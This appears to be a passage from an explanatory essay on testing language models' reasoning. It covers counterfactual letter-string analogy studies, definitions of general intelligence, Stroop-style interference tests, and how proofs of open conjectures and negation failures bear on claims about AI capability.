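In the shuffled alphabet, n follows t, so the last letter has again moved one place. The letter after c is s, so the answer is p d i s. A solver who falls back on the normal alphabet, where d follows c, will write p d i d. The shuffled alphabet therefore changes a convention, as addition in base nine does.

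Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning*, tested the idea more systematically. They made alphabets with 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters out of place, and two made of symbols. Their problems used six kinds of change, such as adding the next letter, removing a repeated letter or sorting a jumbled string. They gave 136 people 14 problems each and also tested three OpenAI models. Averaged over all the alphabets, people solved 75% of the problems, GPT-3 49%, GPT-4 45% and GPT-3.5 35%. People did about equally well with every alphabet. The models did worse with shuffled letters than with the normal alphabet, and worse still with symbols.

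Lewis and Mitchell checked whether the models understood the shuffled alphabets by asking which letter came before or after a given one. For letters that had moved, GPT-4 named the next letter correctly at least 99% of the time and the previous one at least 93% of the time. It could read the new order but often failed to use it in an analogy. Lewis and Mitchell suggest that the earlier successes may have come more from similar sequences in the training text than from abstract reasoning.

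### Is counting the problem?

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, reply that a shuffled alphabet adds the separate task of converting letters into positions, which requires exact counting, and that language models are bad at this. To test this explanation, they compared 196 people with a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code, on problems in which letters moved one or two places.

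GPT-4 alone solved 21.7% of the problems. When it could run code, its accuracy did not differ significantly from people's. The code-running version solved 22.5% when the researchers told it not to use code, so the improvement came from the code rather than another difference between the versions. Reasoning in writing without code improved GPT-4's accuracy somewhat, but it remained well below people's.

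GPT-4 wrote the code without being asked, and used it only to look up positions. In one problem, q a h v became q a h m, and the model had to change k w b f in the same way. The code found v at position 15 and m at position 17 (counting from zero). GPT-4 concluded that the last letter moves two places, and correctly answered k w b t. Without code, it correctly stated the distance between two letters only 10.8% of the time, even though the letters were never more than two places apart.

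"Human level" accuracy was not very high on these problems. In an earlier version of their paper, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) report that GPT-4 with code made 50 errors on 120 problems, an accuracy of 58%. It solved all ten problems in which the last letter moved one place, but none of the 20 in which it had to repair a sequence with one wrong letter. In 16 of those 20, its answer followed another rule that also fitted the example. It is debatable whether such answers should count as errors. In one sorting problem, x k l y w becomes x y l k w, and the solver must change h r q a j in the same way. The answer key accepts only j r q a h, which is sorted by the shuffled alphabet, but swapping the second and fourth letters also explains the example and gives h a q r j.

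Lewis and Mitchell reject the counting explanation in a rejoinder (Lewis and Mitchell, *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, 2024). They argue that a solver needs to know only which letter comes after b, not that b is the sixth letter. They add that code helped most where positions turn the puzzle into a familiar number pattern, and less with repairing and sorting.

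Their comprehension check supports their argument for problems where letters move one place. A model can name the letter after t by finding t in the prompt and copying the next letter, without counting. Counting is a more plausible obstacle when letters move two places, and the 21.7% figure includes both kinds of problem.

Evidence from children also suggests that counting is not the whole explanation. *Can Large Language Models generalize analogy solving like children can?* (2024) tested adults, children and four models from 2024 on simpler letter-string analogies in the normal alphabet, the Greek alphabet and a list of symbols. The models did at least as well as children in the normal alphabet but much worse with symbols, whereas familiarity made no difference to the children. One of the models, Claude 3.5, was good at naming neighbouring letters and symbols in all three alphabets, but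 its analogies got worse as the alphabet became less familiar.

### Trouble with an unfamiliar order

The models' errors had more to do with order than with unfamiliar characters. In the study with children, the models had no trouble with rules that only repeat a character, even in the symbol alphabet, but they failed on rules that depend on which symbol comes before or after another.

Number puzzles in Lewis and Mitchell's rejoinder fit this pattern. The solver must fill the empty cell of a three-by-three grid, such as one whose rows are 2 3 4, 3 4 5 and 4 5 blank. GPT-4's accuracy fell only from 81.0% to 79.2% when symbols replaced the digits. But the symbol version left out puzzles in which the numbers rise or fall, because the symbols had no order. Together, these results suggest that the model has difficulty working with an order it has only just been given, which is a narrower weakness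 than an inability to reason by analogy but a broader one than poor counting.

But it doesn't explain why GPT-4's accuracy fell from 81.0% to 47.7% when the empty cell was in a random position instead of the bottom right corner, while people's rose from 71.5% to 77.1%. This change involved no new order, and GPT-4 could identify where the empty cell was in all nine positions. A text predictor may do better with a gap at the end because the answer then continues the text.

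People coped well with a new alphabet, but they did much worse when the analogy included one further complication, such as a target string in reverse order. Their accuracy fell from 75.4% to 35.8%, and GPT-4's fell from 45.2% to 27.1%.

All the models in this dispute date from 2024 or earlier, and none is a reasoning model. The results are therefore better evidence about what such tests can show than about the strongest models of December 2026.

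### What each side requires of a general ability

Lewis and Mitchell think a general ability should work about equally well when a problem changes form but still requires the same abstract reasoning. They care most about the first attempt, with a simple prompt and no examples or tools.

Webb and colleagues want to separate the ability under test from the skills that support it. A child who can't read the instructions may fail a reasoning test without being bad at reasoning. Webb and colleagues accept the use of code because GPT-4 restated the puzzle in numbers without being told to. They note that people also solve unfamiliar problems by turning them into familiar ones.

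Part of the disagreement is therefore about whether the tests should measure the model alone or the model with its tools. The same question arises for GPT-5.4, which wrote Brainfuck programs mainly by writing Python programs that generated them.

Each standard can also mislead. If every failure can be blamed on a supporting skill, no result can count against a general ability, so that skill needs a separate test. Webb and colleagues provide one for letter distances. Under Lewis and Mitchell's standard, a failure may wrongly count against a general ability, because a change that seems superficial can add work, as base nine did by making the numbers longer.

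### Two definitions of general intelligence

Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills across a range of tasks. The definition accounts for what the system started with, how much experience it had and how far the new tasks differ from that experience. It distinguishes intelligence from the skill it produces, because a system with unlimited training could become very good at many tasks and still be unable to handle anything new.

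Chollet's definition of intelligence does not list resistance to habits as a separate ability, but a system that keeps using an old rule will need more examples to master a new one. The most informative measurement would then be how quickly a model adapts, not how well it does at first. GPT-4, for example, became much better at base-nine addition after sixteen worked examples. That is fast learning if one counts only those examples, but the definition also takes into account the great deal of practice GPT-4 already had with ordinary addition.

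*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in the range and level of its mental abilities. Its framework adapts the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human abilities based on decades of psychological testing, and scores an AI from 0% to 100%.

The score covers ten equally weighted areas, including general knowledge, mathematics, reasoning, working memory and speed. The ability to suppress a habitual response is not one of them, although some individual tests may require it. A model that lacks this ability would lose points only where the weakness affects one of the ten areas.

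Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to the equal weights. An AI that could store no long-term memories would lose only ten points, but might hardly deserve to be called generally intelligent. One could say the same of an AI that knew every subject but could not depart from its usual answers. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects that the definition does not state whether it is enough for a model to show an ability when prompted. This matters for anti-default tasks because a model might reason well about a negated question only if the prompt explains how to read "not".

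### Habits in people

People also fail to resist habits, so such a failure alone doesn't show a lack of general intelligence. In the Stroop test, a person sees the word "red" printed in blue and has to name the colour of the ink. Reading is so automatic that people are slower and make more mistakes when the word doesn't match the ink. Psychologists use the test to measure inhibitory control, the ability to suppress a strong response and give one that fits the goal instead. A smaller slowdown indicates better control, as *The role of inhibitory control in garden-path sentence processing* (2024) explains.

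The Hayling test comes even closer to banning an obvious word. A person hears a sentence missing its last word, such as "The captain stayed with the sinking...". In one part of the test they complete it normally, and in the other they must give a word that makes no sense there, such as "banana". People generally take longer in the second part and sometimes say "ship" or a related word. Nobody concludes from this that they have forgotten what captains do or don't understand the instruction.

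People can also adjust how much control they use. They do better on a mismatched Stroop word when the previous word was also mismatched, an effect that *Conflict Adaptation in Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes as a sign of control. So a single error shows little about a person's general intelligence compared with how often they make such errors and whether they can reduce them.

### Stroop tests of language models

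Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *CogBattery*, adapted 13 psychological tests to text and gave them to 54 open models. In their version of the Stroop test, the prompt gives a word and a separate colour label, and the model must name the label. The table compares the models' average accuracy with published results for people.

| | Word and colour match | Word and colour differ | Answered with the word when they differ |
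|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97.6% | 92.5% | 4.2% |
| Models | 92.6% | 55.5% | 37.6% |

Models of every family were much more distracted than people, but the nine models with at least 27 billion parameters did far better. Conflict raised their error rate by about 4 percentage points more than it raised people's, a difference that could be due to chance, and only three of them were more distracted than people.

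The comparison isn't quite fair to either side. The people saw coloured words and had to respond quickly, while the models saw text and had no time limit. Nobody tested people on the untimed text version, where they might make almost no mistakes. In another test, participants had to respond to one colour and hold back for others. People wrongly responded 21.4% of the time and none of the nine large models ever did, probably because only the people were under time pressure.

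A correct answer can also hide interference from a habit, as it does when a person names the right colour but takes longer. Wang (2026), in *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets*, measured this in 11 small open models or versions of models. In one prompt, a glossary defines "doctor" as "forest" and the model must give a word related to "doctor", using only the glossary. The correct answer is "forest", and the habitual one is "hospital". A neutral prompt defines "class" as "forest" instead, so that "hospital" has no special connection to the question. The score is:

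S = log P(forest) − log P(hospital)

Gemma 2 2B scored 16.8 on the neutral prompt and 8.0 on the prompt about the doctor, which correspond to odds of about 19 million to one and 3,000 to one in favour of the right answer. An accuracy test would show no difference, because the right answer was the more probable one both times. But the odds fell by a factor of more than 6,000, and a drop that large could cause an error on a question where the right answer started with lower odds.

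Average interference was positive in all 11 cases, between 1.3 and 2.7 points. For most kinds of redefinition, interference was greater when the model had a stronger preference for the habitual word. The exception was words redefined as their opposites, such as "small" meaning "big", for which Wang found no clear relationship.

To remove the interference, the model has to keep the new meaning strong as well as suppress the habit. In five of the smallest models, Wang used activation patching on prompts with opposites, replacing some internal states with those from a neutral prompt. Replacing the states for the defined word, its new meaning and the later question word restored 92% to 106% of the lost preference for the right answer. When Wang took the state for the new meaning from a different example, recovery was lower every time, although the habitual word still lost support.

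### Missing ability, weak control or neither

Someone who calls blue ink "red" in a Stroop test can usually see that the ink is blue. The ability is there, but the person has failed to control which response comes out. A neutral condition, in which no habit competes with the right answer, makes it possible to estimate the two problems separately:

ability gap = 100% − accuracy in the neutral condition

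control gap = accuracy in the neutral condition − accuracy in the conflict condition

A model that scores 95% when no habitual answer competes with the correct one, and 55% when one does, has an ability gap of 5 points and a control gap of 40. If it scores 55% in both conditions, the ability gap is 45 points and the control gap is zero, so habit doesn't explain its errors.

For letter strings, symbols provide a rough neutral condition because they have no habitual order. If habit were the main problem, models should do better with symbols than with shuffled letters, but they did worse. In a sample of GPT-4's errors, Lewis and Mitchell classed 33% as misapplied rules, a category that included falling back on the normal alphabet along with several other mistakes, so this habit explains at most a third of the sample. The comparison with symbols is imperfect, since a partly shuffled alphabet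 still contains familiar stretches and the symbol problems used only two of the six kinds of change. Even so, GPT-4 appears to have failed mainly because it lacked an ability, at least when it had to answer at once and without tools.

Other failures look more like weak control. Small models wrote short answers when told not to use commas, but some could rewrite a long answer without them, so those models had the ability and didn't use it on the first attempt. In the Stroop test, the models' high accuracy when word and colour match can't settle whether their failures come from weak control, because a model that repeats the word will also get those cases right.

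A model may also fail for reasons other than a lack of ability or control. It may have declined the request or mistaken an odd question for a typing error, and a clearer prompt or a different policy could then change the result.

The distinction between weak control and a missing ability matters less to someone who needs a reliable assistant than to someone studying intelligence. If a model deletes the wrong file because it ignored "not", the file is gone even if the model can interpret the word correctly. But the distinction still affects the remedy, because better instructions, checking or a second draft may be enough for weak control, whereas a missing ability calls for more training or a tool.

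### Do the scores go together?

If anti-default tasks measured a single ability, a model that did well on one should usually do well on others. Hou and colleagues tested this idea most broadly, with 13 tasks sorted into five groups by what psychologists use them to measure. The cognitive control group contained the Stroop test, the test of holding back a response, and a test of naming a symbol while ignoring its neighbours.

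Scores within the groups were no more closely correlated than scores from different groups; the average correlation was about 0.02 lower within groups. The groups also didn't reliably help predict the scores of model families that the researchers had left out. About 15% of all possible groupings of the same sizes did at least as well.

Instead, the main pattern was a single dimension that accounted for 39% of the variation across all 13 tasks and had a correlation of 0.80 with model size (on a logarithmic scale). Larger models tended to do better on most of the tasks, and there was no clear sign of a separate ability for control. The study could have missed one, since it covered only a few control tasks and no closed models. Hou and colleagues also found no firm evidence that people differ from models in this respect. In a sample of 345 people, scores on tasks in the same group were somewhat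 more closely related than scores on tasks in different groups, but the difference between people and models was within the margin of error.

Inverse IFEval gave similarly mixed results, with scores closely related for only some types of instruction. A good score on one anti-default task is therefore weak evidence of how a model will do on the others, especially after allowing for the model's general strength.

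No published study appears to test whether anti-default scores predict performance at real work. Such a study could take models with similar scores on ordinary benchmarks and give them jobs with unusual requirements, such as a company's own programming conventions. If the anti-default scores improved predictions of which models did the jobs well, they would be measuring something useful beyond puzzles.

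### What proofs and repeated answers show

By late 2026, AI systems had proved major open conjectures in mathematics and computer science. One was the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find approximate solutions to certain problems. OpenAI released a proof in October, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). That same month, Yoon and colleagues reported that GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 often repeated their original answer when "not" was added to a question.

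A proof of an open conjecture is strong evidence that the AI system that produced it can construct a long, correct argument that was not in its training data. It refutes the claim that AI systems can only recite. But it does not show how often the system succeeds, because people or programs can check many attempts and keep the one that works. If each attempt had a 0.1% chance of success, 5,000 independent attempts would produce at least one proof more than 99% of the time.

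A proof does not settle whether the system is generally intelligent under either definition. Chollet's definition would also require knowing how much training went into the result. The framework by Hendrycks and colleagues gives mathematics 10% of the total score, so proving even a famous conjecture could add no more than that.

The repeated answers show that two commercial models were unreliable on one kind of question with one kind of wording. They don't show that the models can't process negation, since Claude Sonnet 5 made no mistakes on logic problems that specified how to interpret "not". They are also weak evidence about the systems that produced the proofs, because those were different systems working under different conditions.

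The two findings are compatible because a proof shows what a system can achieve at its best, while the negation test measures how often a model succeeds on a single attempt. Different claims about capability need different evidence:

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The system can do this | A verified success, with the tools, human help and number of attempts stated |
| The model does this reliably | A success rate over many ordinary requests, counting every attempt |
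| The skill is general | Similar accuracy under several changes that don't make the task harder |
| The model can't do this | Failure despite clear instructions, examples, time to reason and any tools the claim allows |

Claims that a model can't do something are especially easy to make too early. Without further training, GPT-4 went from solving about a fifth of the shuffled-alphabet problems to matching people once it could run code. GPT-5.4, also without further training, went from solving very few Brainfuck problems to nearly all of them once it could test programs and generate them in Python.
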